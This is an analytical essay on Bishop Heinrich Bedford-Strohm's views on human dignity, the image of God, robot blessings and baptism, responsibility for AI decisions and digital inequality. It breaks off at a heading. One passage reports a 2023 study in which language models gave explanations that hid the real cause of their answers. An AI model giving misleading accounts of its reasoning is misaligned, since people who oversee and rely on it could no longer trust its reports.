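# Heinrich Bedford-Strohm on human dignity, the image of God and the limits of machines

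## Human dignity and the image of God: the October 2024 talk on theology and AI

Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, born in 1960, is a German Lutheran theologian and bishop. In speeches and interviews since 2021, he has argued that human dignity comes from God, that artificial intelligence (AI) is an instrument, and that people are responsible for what it does. His background is in social ethics, the study of how institutions ought to treat people. He taught systematic theology at the University of Bamberg before serving as bishop of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Bavaria from 2011 to 2023. From 2014 to 2021 he also chaired the council of the Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), the federation of the country's Lutheran, Reformed and United regional churches. Since 2022 he has been moderator (chair) of the central committee of the World Council of Churches (WCC), a fellowship of about 350 Protestant,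 Orthodox, Anglican and other churches. He visited the Vatican in that role in February 2026, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Christian Unity's *WCC Leadership visits the Vatican and meets Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

None of these offices lets him lay down doctrine. A Bavarian bishop governs together with a synod and persuades mainly by preaching and argument. The EKD chair is the best-known public voice of German Protestantism, and *Bischofsbericht* (Gohl, 2025), a report by the bishop of the neighbouring church in Württemberg, still introduces him as the former council chair. The central committee is the WCC's chief governing body between assemblies and usually meets every two years, according to the World Council of Churches' *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023). The committee can adopt statements on behalf of the WCC, but its moderator's talks express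 only his own views, and even the committee cannot bind the member churches. Those churches represent more than 580 million Christians, whom his words may reach but who do not necessarily agree with him.

### What the image of God is supposed to be

In the first chapter of the Bible, God creates human beings in God's own image (Genesis 1:27). Theologians call this teaching the image of God, or *imago Dei* in Latin, and many Christians base human dignity on it. Human dignity here means the worth that every person has regardless of achievement or ability, and that others must respect. Genesis does not explain what the image is. In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Marius Dorobantu (2022) sorts theologians' answers into three groups.

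The oldest reading locates the image of God in a human ability, usually reason. It owes much to Aristotle's definition of the human being as a rational animal, and it has few defenders left, because biologists have found most of the relevant abilities, at least in part, in other species. In a second reading, the image is a task God gives humanity, to govern and care for the rest of creation. Kings in the ancient Near East similarly counted as images of their gods because they ruled on the gods' behalf. The relational reading places the image in people's relationships with God and with one another. Its defenders point out that Christians understand God as a Trinity, three persons in relation, and that the verse in Genesis mentions male and female immediately after the image. Dorobantu cites the Swiss theologian Karl Barth (1886–1968) for this reading, and Bedford-Strohm also relies on Barth.

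The choice matters a good deal once machines can do clever things. People differ in how well they reason, newborns cannot yet do it, and dementia can take the ability away. If human worth depended on reasoning, it would rise and fall with that ability, and a machine that reasoned better would have a claim to more of it. A person does not have to achieve anything to receive the worth that God gives, and cannot lose it later.

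Lutherans already think this way about salvation. The central doctrine of the Reformation, justification, is that God accepts people by grace and not for their works. Martin Luther expressed the idea behind it in his Heidelberg Disputation of 1518, where he wrote that human love responds to what it finds attractive, whereas God's love makes its object attractive. Justification concerns the sinner's standing before God, while the doctrine of the image of God concerns everyone, believer or not. But a Lutheran who has learned that works do not earn God's acceptance will find it natural that they do not earn dignity either.

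Bedford-Strohm also speaks of worth in this way when he is not discussing intelligent machines. In a lecture in Landau in September 2021, he suggested that the church should write to the families of newborn children, as baby food makers do, with the message "Du bist ein Kind Gottes, unendlich kostbar" (you are a child of God, infinitely precious) (Bedford-Strohm, *Update der Reformation*, 2021). A newborn child has not yet accomplished anything. In June 2026, while discussing the duties of governments rather than AI, he told the WCC's executive committee that churches must bear witness to the "God given dignity of every human being" (World Council of Churches, *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence*, 2026).

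Bedford-Strohm's argument implies that a machine cannot earn dignity by becoming better at human tasks, any more than a person can, though this is an inference and not his own statement. The World Evangelical Alliance's Mission Commission draws the conclusion explicitly. It holds that dignity does not depend on intelligence, productivity or usefulness, and that AI does not bear the image of God.

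### The talk

Bedford-Strohm applied these ideas to AI at an online seminar that the WCC and the Canadian Council of Churches held on 1 October 2024. The talk is easily misdated to November because the WCC publicised the recording only on 2 December, in a release that opens with a working group's meeting on 27 November. The seminar was the second in a series on faith and the life sciences. According to the World Council of Churches' *Webinar will offer theological lens on artificial intelligence* (2024), the organisers wanted to know how Christian ideas of personhood and the image of God are challenged by generative AI and by transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology. The four other speakers included an Orthodox and a Roman Catholic theologian.

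The fullest written account is by Manuel David Morales (2024), an astrophysicist at the University of Guadalajara in Mexico, who condensed each contribution into a few bullet points for AI and Faith's *Summary of the Webinar "Theology and Artificial Intelligence"*. The World Council of Churches' *View a webinar to explore theology and AI* (2024) prints several of the same points as direct quotations from Bedford-Strohm, but in almost exactly Morales's wording. Both texts are therefore safer to rely on for the steps of the talk than for its phrasing.

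Bedford-Strohm opened by asking how far technology meant to enhance human beings is compatible with the conviction that God created them in God's image. He took the opposing view from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose popular books describe living things, including people, as algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for processing information, that run on cells. If people are only algorithms, nothing rules out replacing them with faster ones that run on something else. Bedford-Strohm contrasted this with a Christian picture of humanity, in which God has entrusted people with rule over what he made, but they still rank below him. This alludes to Psalm 8, where the poet marvels that God should care about human beings at all, then calls them a little lower than God and rulers over the rest of creation.

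This does not refute Harari, and it is not clear that it needs to. Dorobantu concedes that, in natural science terms, humans and computers are both machines, of different types, and that this is very hard to dispute on scientific grounds alone. But if God confers dignity on people, it does not depend on what they are made of. Bedford-Strohm could accept that the brain computes and still hold that God made people in God's image. He does have to reject the further claim that computation is the whole truth about a person, but that is a philosophical claim that brain scans do not establish.

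He then turned to Barth, who taught that Christians should learn what a human being is from the humanity of Jesus, rather than start with a general definition of humanity and fit Jesus into it. Bedford-Strohm took two features of being human from this: relationality, meaning that people exist only in relation to others, and vulnerability, the capacity to suffer and be hurt.

In the talk, Bedford-Strohm briefly repeated what he had said three years earlier. Near the end of a speech in Berlin on 18 September 2021, he quoted Barth as saying that anyone who does not reckon from the outset with the fellow human being does not see the human being at all (Bedford-Strohm, 2021, *Digital Justice*). He added that a vague humanity with some vague relationality was not enough. Jesus was a particular person, whom others tortured and abused and who had no power to stop them, and so "relationality, theologically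 understood, is therefore, always relationality from below". His account of relationship starts with the person who is being hurt and judges everyone else's situation from that person's, though a theory of relationship could just as well start from friendship between equals or the pleasures of good company. In the same speech he called the image of God a source of equality.

Bedford-Strohm then argued that suffering and imperfection belong in a true picture of human beings, and that AI should therefore be used to relieve suffering, not to perfect people. The argument is consistent only if we distinguish being able to suffer from actually suffering. Otherwise, it is unclear why we should relieve something that belongs to being human. A doctor who uses AI to find a tumour early spares the patient some suffering, but the patient is still mortal, will fall ill again and still needs other people.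 A transhumanist who wants to copy minds onto computers hopes to end this vulnerability altogether.

He supported the distinction with the story of the tree of life. In Genesis 3, after the first couple eat from the forbidden tree of knowledge, God bars the way to the tree of life, whose fruit would let people live for ever. Bedford-Strohm read the ban as an act of love that protects people from striving to be eternal, and he saw the same striving in many fantasies about AI. In the text, God's only stated reason is that the man might eat and live for ever. But Irenaeus of Lyon had offered a similar reading in the second century, when he held that God barred the way out of pity, so that sin would not go on without end. Bedford-Strohm concluded that AI has no religious significance and is "only an instrument" for helping other people responsibly.

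### Where the argument is exposed

Put as premises, with the link to dignity supplied from his other speeches, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. God made human beings in God's image, and their dignity comes from this.
2. Christians learn what a human being is by looking at the humanity of Jesus.
3. Jesus lived with and for others, and others could wound and kill him. Relationality and vulnerability therefore belong to being human.
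4. A technology that relieves suffering serves such a being. A technology that promises to remove all its limits mistakes what it is.
5. AI is something that people make and use. It therefore has no religious significance, and the responsibility for it lies with people.

The second premise will persuade only Christians, and not all of them, but a reader who rejects it can still accept the third, because infants die if nobody cares for them and adults fall ill. But the first four steps are about human beings and don't establish what a machine is or might become. Relationality and vulnerability don't set people apart from everything else either, since dogs have both. To get from the fourth step to the fifth, he needs another premise, that God has not entered into the same relation with machines as with people. Neither written account of the talk contains an argument for it.

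Dorobantu argues that if AI reached the human level, the reading of the image as a task would suffer first, because a machine might look after the earth better than people have done. The relational reading would also come under pressure if machines became capable of personal relationships. He wrote in 2022 that no program had passed Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses by text and has to tell machine from human. That changed in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Passing the test does not prove that a machine is a self that can have relationships, and Dorobantu never supposed that it would. But he thinks it unwise to declare that machines can never become selves as long as nobody can explain what makes a human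 being one.

He still expects the relational reading to survive, provided that theologians stress vulnerability. In his view, people seek one another out because they are mortal and incomplete, and a machine with backup copies on several computers does not share that vulnerability. He also thinks it would be too rational to fall in love. That second reason is less convincing now, because today's language models learn from an enormous body of human writing and don't talk as if they were coldly calculating the best outcome. The point about backups is stronger, but it is a prediction about how engineers will build machines. Someone could build a robot with a single body and no copies, so a doctrine of human dignity ought not to depend on that prediction.

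Bedford-Strohm could give a reply that his theology leaves open, which is that conversing well does not bring a machine into the relation that makes people human. In Barth's thought, that relation begins with God, who addresses people before they answer. Newborn children and patients in a coma cannot converse, yet God's relation to them is no weaker, so the relation does not depend on conversation. *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026), an editorial in the American Jesuit monthly America Magazine, comes close to this argument in holding that God's action gives human beings "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares".

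This is a good reply to Dorobantu's worry, since it makes test scores irrelevant. But nobody outside the faith has a reason to accept it, and even within the faith it proves less than it seems to. If the relation depends on God's free choice, theologians cannot deduce from the nature of machines that God will never choose them. They can say only that the Bible records no such choice. Some theologians are more open to the possibility. Anne Foerst, who worked in both theology and computer science, argued in 1998 that the image of God does not make people different in kind from animals or machines. Thomas Schärtl (2025), in *Anthropologie à Dieu*, also responds to AI by describing the human being as the creature that encounters God, but he does not treat this trait as exclusive. Bedford-Strohm's denial that AI has religious significance thus goes further than his premises, which support something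 like "none that Christians have been told of".

Tracy Trothen, a theologian at Queen's University in Canada, said at the same webinar that relationships with AI affect people emotionally, cognitively, morally and even spiritually. She mentioned studies in which chatbots such as Replika, an AI companion app, made users less lonely. She also doubted that anyone can say where the normal ends and enhancement begins. Heart surgery once shocked people because they considered the heart sacred, but it is now routine.

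Her second point is a serious objection to the rule "relieve suffering, do not perfect". The rule works well for tumours and uploaded minds, but most of the hard cases lie in between. A drug that slows ageing, for example, both relieves suffering and perfects. The rule also doesn't settle the case of the companion app, which relieves loneliness, a form of suffering, by supplying a substitute for company.

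Bedford-Strohm's position is easier to defend on spiritual effects, because an instrument can change people's inner lives and remain an instrument. In Landau he said that the printing press's effect on piety could hardly be overestimated, and he described residents with severe dementia in a care home in Fürth who smiled when a son or grandchild appeared on a tablet. The tablet mattered to them because of who was on the other side. A chatbot has no grandchild on the other side, so it is harder to call it an instrument. If it is a tool, it could be the tool of the user who confides in it at night or of the company that designed it to be confided in. Trothen did not conclude that machines should take over. She wanted AI to help people care for one another, and she warned the churches against handing over their own duty of care.

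### Dignity and moral status in 2026

During 2026 a related question that philosophers had discussed, whether AI systems have moral status, began to influence company policy. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. In October Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them, though it said it was very uncertain whether they have moral status, Business Standard reported that month in "Can AI 'feel' pain?". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, holds that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to a December 2026 TechSpot report, he also considers it dangerous to teach models that their welfare matters, because such models will be hard to control. On 30 October Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists that granting AI rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility,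 Catholic World News reported.

Bedford-Strohm's position is the closest to the pope's. He too ties the difference between people and machines to responsibility, which he believes no robot can take on. When the pope published an encyclical on AI in May 2026, Bedford-Strohm welcomed it, saying that "the core issue is also the concept of humanity", in the World Council of Churches' *What kind of world are we hoping to build* (2026). In June he went further and described Leo as speaking for all Christians, according to e-cirkev.cz's *Moderator's Address* (2026), a Czech church report. He made both remarks months before the warning about personhood, so he was not endorsing it.

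It is harder to tell whether he would object to Anthropic's ban, but his argument does not require him to. Christians have never taught that animals bear the image of God, yet the Book of Proverbs describes the righteous as caring for their animals, so moral status can extend to beings without that dignity. Suleyman's confidence that machines do not suffer would have to rest on evidence about machines, which a doctrine about human beings does not provide. If some machine turned out to be able to suffer, a theologian who begins "from below", with whoever is being hurt, would have better grounds than most for forbidding cruelty to it.

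## Can a robot be baptised or held responsible? The October 2021 interview and the Landau lecture

In October 2021 the journalist Anna Lutz interviewed Bedford-Strohm, then chair of the EKD council, for the German Christian magazine PRO. She first asked whether he would baptise a robot. He answered that human beings can reflect on themselves, speak with God and give an account of themselves. A robot cannot take on this responsibility, he said, because it is programmed, and it is not creative. He concluded, "Deswegen werde ich wohl nie einen Roboter taufen" (so I will probably never baptise a robot). When Lutz asked whether he would let a robot bless him, he said yes, because he believes a Bible verse always works, whether a person or a robot speaks it to him or he reads it himself.

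*Kirche und Digitalisierung* (Jung, Schwier and Stoellger, 2022) includes a lecture of 23 October 2021 in which Volker Jung quoted both answers. Jung headed the Protestant Church in Hesse and Nassau, which had built the blessing robot that Bedford-Strohm discussed later in the interview.

Bedford-Strohm can consistently accept blessings spoken by a robot and reject the baptism of a robot. When a robot speaks a blessing, the words are meant for a person and the machine only conveys them. If a pastor baptised a robot, the robot itself would receive God's promise.

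### The blessing robot

The robot, BlessU-2, stood in Wittenberg from May to September 2017, at an exhibition for the 500th anniversary of the Reformation. The engineer and media artist Alexander Wiedekind-Klein helped the church build it from a cash machine. It was 1.8 metres tall, with movable eyebrows and a small screen for a mouth, according to a description reproduced in Grethlein's *Benedictio ex machina* (2018). Visitors used a touchscreen in its chest to choose a male or female voice and a type of blessing, such as encouragement. The robot then picked one of more than 40 Bible verses, raised its arms, lit the lamps in its palms and spoke. It gave more than 600 blessings in the first week, according to the Protestant Church in Hesse and Nassau's *BlessU-2*.

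The church said it did not want to replace pastors, and its pastors gave blessings a few steps away. It wanted visitors to ask what a blessing is and who can give one. Religion News Service's *Blessing robots* (2017) describes an elderly woman who let the robot bless her only because her grandson insisted, and who cried afterwards because it had picked her confirmation verse. Some visitors came back several times but turned down a blessing from the church's spokesman, Fabian Vogt, telling him they disliked the church but liked the robot's blessing.

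Another woman jumped when the machine told her, "I have called you by name; you are mine." It did not know her name. But a pastor who reads that verse aloud is not the "I" in it either, because the speaker in Isaiah is God. This is the best case for Bedford-Strohm's answer, but it depends on the robot having so little intelligence, since BlessU-2 recited stored scripture. In June 2023, the theologian Jonas Simmerlein had ChatGPT write most of a service, including the sermon, which avatars on a screen delivered at a church in Fürth, in Bedford-Strohm's diocese. "A Bible verse always works" gives no reason to trust a blessing that a language model has composed.

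### Stoellger's objection

Philipp Stoellger, dean of the theological faculty at Heidelberg, responded to Jung the same evening. He was unpersuaded by Bedford-Strohm's answer and asked how the bishop knows that a Bible verse always works. If it does, he argued, people should accept the sacraments from robots too. Augustine taught that a sacrament works even when the priest is a bad man (Stoellger imagined one who deals drugs on the side), so it should work even better from a robot, which cannot sin. The church could then solve its shortage of pastors by ordaining robots, he said, and would never have to pay them a pension.

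Stoellger's serious point was that God's promise to a person (*promissio*, in Luther's Latin) needs living, bodily interaction, and that a computer voice is fundamentally different from a living one. The church may therefore have to distinguish a ritual from its simulation, as it already distinguishes faith from simulated faith.

The difference between channel and recipient does not answer the first part of this objection, because a robot that baptised a child would be a channel just like the one that blesses. Bedford-Strohm needs a reason why a machine may read out a verse but not administer a sacrament, and his remarks on responsibility can provide one. A pastor who baptises acts for the church and answers to it. The Augsburg Confession of 1530, the basic Lutheran statement of faith, reserves the public administration of sacraments for people whom the church has properly called. Augustine's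 rule protects a congregation from the failings of whoever holds the office, but somebody has to hold it. A robot that cannot take responsibility cannot hold an office, even if it is sinless, but it may read out a verse because that requires no office.

This reply implies that BlessU-2 blesses people only in the sense that a printed Bible does. Bedford-Strohm seems to accept this limit, since he put hearing a robot and reading for oneself on the same level. Grethlein, a practical theologian, largely agrees. He argues that every blessing needs a medium because God is not directly accessible, and that human beings are media too, though ones with a life story. He sees a robot in a suitable setting as one more instrument for reminding people that God has blessed them, "nicht mehr und nicht weniger" (no more and no less).

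Stoellger's demand for living interaction looks too strict, because it would also count against letters, broadcast services and reading the Bible alone. But he is right to object to the word "always". According to the Augsburg Confession, the Holy Spirit brings about faith through the gospel where and when God pleases. Bedford-Strohm may have had in mind Isaiah's promise that God's word will not return empty, but that promise does not guarantee an effect at each hearing. If he had said that a Bible verse can work through any medium, most Lutherans would have agreed.

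### Why infants are a problem for his answer

The reasons he gave for not baptising a robot would also rule out newborns, who cannot reflect on themselves, pray or give an account of anything. Yet Lutheran churches routinely baptise them. In the Landau lecture a few weeks earlier, Bedford-Strohm had regretted that the church does not send new parents an invitation to baptism. Luther dealt with the difficulty about infants in his Large Catechism of 1529, where he wrote that faith does not make a baptism but receives it, so its validity does not depend on the recipient's abilities.

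The expectation that infants will acquire these abilities later does not explain every infant baptism, because the churches also baptise infants who never will, owing to a severe disability. If infants are baptised because they belong to a species whose members normally have such abilities, then the criterion is the species and not the ability. The explanation that best fits Bedford-Strohm's theology is his own account of the image of God, that God's relation to people comes before anything they can do. If so, he did not need the list of abilities. He could have said that Christians have a command from Jesus to baptise people and no command to baptise machines.

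This would also spare him from revising the list whenever engineers make progress. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Transhumanismus*, a piece in the German Catholic monthly Herder Korrespondenz, likewise holds that the decisive question is not which last ability we can still reserve for human beings.

### "In a hundred years"

At the end of the Landau lecture, on 17 September 2021, Bedford-Strohm called the capacity for responsibility an essential dimension of human freedom and the most striking difference between a human being and a humanoid robot, however human-like AI may make the robot. He said: "Ein Roboter kann keine Verantwortung übernehmen. Ein Mensch schon." (A robot cannot take responsibility. A human being can.) He added that this is true today and will still be true in a hundred years, and that it is why people have the task of shaping digital technology responsibly.

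Bedford-Strohm ends the lecture there, without saying why a robot cannot take responsibility. In the interview he gives two kinds of reason. One is that robots are programmed and not creative, but this is a claim about how they work, and engineers could make it false. The other is that people must answer to God and to others. Only this second kind, which concerns what responsibility is, could support a statement about the next hundred years.

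"Programmed" describes BlessU-2 well, since somebody had to enter the verses and the rule for choosing among them, but it describes a language model poorly. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits the examples and feedback it receives. Nobody writes the rules the model ends up with, and nobody can fully read them. People still choose the data and the goals, so the model is programmed in a looser sense, but in that sense parents and schools also program children. Lutherans in particular should hesitate to argue that something cannot be responsible because something else has shaped it. In *The Bondage of the Will* (1525), Luther denied that people can turn to God by their own free choice, yet still held them guilty.

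The claim about creativity was already doubtful in 2021. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake because hardly any human player would have considered it. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Humanistischer Pressedienst's report on a symposium in Nuremberg, notes that by October 2026 an AI had solved hundreds of the most demanding mathematical problems. A proof that nobody had found before is original by any ordinary standard. It was also never clear why responsibility should require creativity, since a bookkeeper is responsible for the books even without having original ideas.

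The other, better reason starts from the German word for responsibility, *Verantwortung*, which contains the word for answer, *Antwort*. A person is responsible *for* something and *to* someone who may ask about it. Bedford-Strohm included God among those who may ask when he told the executive committee of the World Council of Churches (WCC) in June 2026 that responsibility is "an indispensable dimension of our relationship to God", according to the WCC.

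Unlike dignity or baptism, being answerable in this sense depends on an ability. To answer for an action, a person has to understand the question, know roughly what they did and why, and grasp that someone else has a complaint against them. This is why nobody blames a newborn child or a patient with advanced dementia. "A human being can" is therefore true of most adults but not of everyone, so the Landau sentence separates only competent adults from robots, not all human beings. That does no harm as long as the sentence is used to settle who must answer for a machine. Using it to test who has dignity would be disastrous, and Bedford-Strohm's own theology rules out that use.

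Once an ability is involved, people can ask whether a machine might acquire it. Language models already explain their answers when asked, but the explanations are unreliable. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and justified the choice with arguments that did not mention the pattern. People do this too. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right most often, and none of them named its position as the reason.

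So the main difference may lie in the consequences for the speaker rather than the quality of the explanation. A person who gives a bad account of what they did can lose a job, pay damages, feel ashamed, apologise and be forgiven. A present-day AI system has no money or position of its own to lose, and it is at best unclear whether it can feel shame. This is a strong reason not to accept a machine's account in place of a person's, though it may not hold for a century. Moos (2021), also a Protestant theologian, is more careful than Bedford-Strohm here. In *Digitaler Animismus*, he assumes that AI systems are not moral subjects and have no dignity, but he calls this a stipulation. It rests on how people treat machines now, and if machines one day behaved so that people could not withhold recognition from them, people would have to discuss the question with the machines as well.

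### The responsibility gap

If no machine can be responsible, there may be some harm for which nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made this point in a 2004 paper on what he called the responsibility gap. We can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and had some control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or operator usually meets this condition. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it operates, so its makers can no longer predict what it will do and its operators can no longer step in. If it causes harm, nobody meets the condition. Matthias concluded that a society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

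One common reply is that people who deploy an unpredictable machine know that it is unpredictable and can answer for taking the risk. In 2022, Maximilian Kiener granted for the sake of argument that there are gaps in responsibility, and proposed that people can close them by making themselves answerable for the harm, even after it has happened. Being answerable means owing the victim an explanation, which is different from deserving blame or punishment. In a later paper, Kiener argued that the usual problem with AI is too many responsible people, not too few, and that dealing with them all is hard in practice.

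Kiener's idea of answerability is close to what Bedford-Strohm means by giving an account. It makes Bedford-Strohm's position easier to defend, because he then has to show only that somebody owes an answer whenever an AI system does damage, not that somebody is to blame.

### A wrongly refused benefit

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The benefits office uses an AI system that a company has trained on past decisions. The system recommends refusal because regular payments into her account look like undeclared wages. The payments are her brother's share of their mother's care costs, as a letter in her file explains. The official has eight minutes for the case. She reads the recommendation but not the letter, and signs the refusal. The woman falls behind with her rent.

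| Who | What they decided | What they can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The official | To sign without reading the letter | This refusal, as far as she had the time and the means to check it |
| The head of the office | To buy the system and allow eight minutes per case | The workload, the training of staff and the errors across all cases |
| The company | Which past decisions to train on and what to test | Weaknesses it knew of or should have found, and whether it told the office |
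| The legislature | To permit such recommendations | The rules, and the applicant's means of appeal |

The table omits the system because the system made none of these choices. It helped cause the refusal, much as a faulty scale helps cause a wrong price.

The official who signed the letter can answer for that case, but her superiors are responsible for the pattern of errors. Suppose that the office has 100 officials and refuses 20,000 applications a year, and that 3 per cent of the refusals are wrong. That makes 600 wrong refusals a year, or about six for each official, who may never hear of most of them. Only someone who sees the figures for the whole office can notice that the system keeps misclassifying family support as wages.

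The official also has a reason to sign. Moos points out that professionals may follow a system's proposal simply to avoid liability if things go wrong. An official who wrongly overrides the system has to explain herself, while one who follows it has an excuse. This can lead to what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

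The example contains a real gap if the facts are different. Suppose there is no letter in the file, the company tested the system properly, the system makes fewer mistakes than officials did before, and the official took her time. The refusal is still wrong, but nobody has been careless. Such cases also happened before there were computers. The woman can still demand that somebody explain the refusal, reverse it, pay what she is owed and apologise, and the office can do all of this without finding a culprit.

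"Responsibility stays with humans" therefore sets requirements for how the office works, and a signature alone does not meet them. The official must be able to see why the system recommended refusal. She needs time to check the recommendation and the authority to disagree, and disagreeing must not require more paperwork than agreeing. Someone senior must count the errors and be able to switch the system off. The applicant must be able to reach a person who can change the decision. People need not do everything themselves. Moos notes that nobody feels degraded when a car turns on its headlights automatically. His test is whether a practice degrades the people involved, and a refusal that no one can explain to the applicant comes close to failing it.

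### What he has said about machines that decide

Bedford-Strohm seems to have said little about AI that makes decisions about people in care homes, hospitals, courts or war. In his known remarks, he states the principle but leaves others to apply it to specific cases.

The World Council of Churches (WCC), which he chairs, has been more specific about weapons. In June 2026 it signed a joint statement by civil society groups that calls on states and technology companies to halt the use of AI in military kill chains, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The statement is the WCC's position, not his own wording. According to the WCC's *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026), the call includes systems that only support decisions or generate targets. It therefore rules out, for attacks, the arrangement in the benefits office, where a machine recommends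 and a person signs.

Germany's Catholic bishops also oppose some civilian uses of AI. Their chairman, Heiner Wilmer, said in September 2026 that algorithms must not decide about access to work, education or medical treatment, and that people must always be able to follow and correct what an AI decides, according to Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe*. Bedford-Strohm's principle is compatible with this position but does not require it, because it would also allow a machine to sort job applicants or patients if a person could really answer for the result.

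## Algorithms, company power and the poor: the Berlin speech of September 2021

Bedford-Strohm took up the question of which people must answer for what machines do in "Digital Justice", the keynote of a Berlin symposium that the WCC organised with other church bodies. His manuscript is dated 18 September 2021, but he gave the speech on 13 September, according to *‘Biblical option for the poor’ must guide digital age, says bishop* (2021), a report by the World Association for Christian Communication (WACC), which co-organised the event. He repeated much of the speech in German in the Landau lecture four days later.

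Near the start of the speech, Bedford-Strohm recalled a young woman from Georgia who had shown him a translation app. She spoke Georgian, and he read her words in German on the screen. It reminded him of Pentecost, when people from many countries hear the apostles in their own languages. But people made the app, just as they made the algorithms that govern most of the digital world. He said these algorithms don't befall us like fate, because those responsible "have a phone number and email account".

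This holds even for feeds that learn from their users, because someone at the company decides what the system should predict, such as clicks or viewing time, and how much each prediction counts. So there is someone to contact, though they may not respond.

### Who is online

Bedford-Strohm then turned to the option for the poor, the principle that Christians should judge social arrangements first by how they affect the poor. He traced it from Israel's liberation from slavery to Jesus's identification with the hungry and the stranger in Matthew 25, and denied that it was the hobby of a few politically biased Christians. He used the principle mainly to decide what to examine first, but it can't determine which policy would help.

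He first observed that many people were missing from the digital world altogether. He cited World Bank statistics showing that 1.2 per cent of people in Eritrea used the internet, compared with 88.1 per cent in Germany. The Eritrean figure now looks too low. The World Bank series, as reproduced in *Internet users for Eritrea* on FRED, the US Federal Reserve's data service, now gives 18.4 per cent for 2021 and 20.0 per cent for 2023. Growth explains only part of the difference. Statisticians have also revised their estimates, and the series now gives 11.2 per cent for 2019, two years before he spoke.

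The gap he described between rich and poor countries is real. In high-income countries 94 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries, according to *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Uganda, which he used in 2021 to illustrate the cost of data, might now be a better example than Eritrea. He said that Ugandans spent on average about 15 per cent of their monthly income on one gigabyte. Only 9.0 per cent of Ugandans were online in 2024, according to Mappr's *Mapped* (2026), which draws on World Bank data.

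He also argued that better networks can make inequality worse, which the think tank Research ICT Africa calls a paradox. The reason is presumably that a person without a phone misses little when hardly anyone is online, but is shut out once employers and schools rely on the internet. He had watched this happen in Germany during the pandemic, when children in poor families competed for the household's one tablet.

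Equal access would not end the inequality either. Bedford-Strohm cited research, collected by the media ethicist Alexander Filipović, on a double spiral in which well-educated people use the internet to learn more and rise further, while people with little education gain less from it and fall further behind. Sarah Macharia of WACC, who responded to the keynote, added an example of technology failing people who are already in the room. At a UN plenary session she attended, the overhead screen displaying the speeches often marked Black and brown speakers who used their own languages as "undecipherable".

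His example of unequal attention is weaker. In January 2015, more than 3.5 million people used the hashtag #JeSuisCharlie within 24 hours of the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. Two days later, he said, Boko Haram massacred 2,000 people in Nigeria, and there was no comparable outcry. The killings, around the town of Baga, actually began before the Paris attack, and the death toll is disputed. The Paris attack did get more attention, but Western newspapers had long given Paris more space than north-eastern Nigeria, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to internet access.

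The school network he described is better evidence that access matters. For the Reformation anniversary in 2017, organisers set out to link 500 Protestant schools online and soon had 660. More than 100 were in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and only one of those had a homepage. When the organisers asked all the schools for "Theses for the Future", the Congolese schools, which had evidently lacked a place to share their ideas, sent in the most.

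### Who holds the data

Bedford-Strohm next discussed a handful of companies. Google handled over 90 per cent of web searches and its nearest competitor, Bing, 2.5 per cent, while Facebook had almost 2.9 billion monthly users. He drew on the theologian Peter Dabrock to explain why AI would strengthen such companies. A platform with many users collects a lot of data about them. The company uses machine learning to find patterns in the data and uses those patterns to build better products. These attract more users, who supply more data, and a start-up cannot break into this cycle.

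Dabrock concluded that monopolisation on this scale had never existed in economic history, which is doubtful, since Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining around 1880. ChatGPT also complicates the argument about start-ups, because it came in 2022 from OpenAI, a company with neither a search engine nor a social network. Language models learn largely from text that developers can collect from the web, so a newcomer could manage without a large store of user data. Bedford-Strohm was right to expect concentration, but part of the barrier to newcomers was the billions needed for computing power.

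Collecting text and speech wherever they can be found also raises a question of justice, which Erin Green, a theologian who works on AI, brought up in her response. Māori who were using speech-to-text software to preserve their language had come into conflict with platform providers over who owned the recordings and could profit from them. Poor people can be disadvantaged by going online on terms set by others, as well as by lacking internet access.

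### How a feed is supposed to produce extremists

Bedford-Strohm's most serious charge is that advertising drives people apart. Put together from Berlin and Landau, the argument has five steps.

1. A platform sells advertising, and it earns more the longer people stay.
2. Its algorithm therefore shows them whatever promises the most advertising revenue.
3. Extreme and hateful content, or plain nonsense, holds attention especially well.
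4. The algorithm therefore pushes such content, although nobody at the company need agree with it.
5. People who see a lot of it become more extreme themselves.

"If algorithms really work like this", Bedford-Strohm said in Berlin, then YouTube and Facebook are the most powerful instruments of the century for turning people into extremists. In Landau he dropped the condition and called digital tribalism the direct consequence of the business model. Both times he cited "studies" without naming any. The published version of the keynote has footnotes for Eritrea, Uganda and Google's market share, but none for this claim.

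Even where he keeps the condition, it isn't enough to support his conclusion. It covers only steps one to four, which are about how algorithms behave. An algorithm could push extreme videos all day at viewers who find them ridiculous, so a conclusion about what happens to people also needs the fifth step.

### What the experiments found

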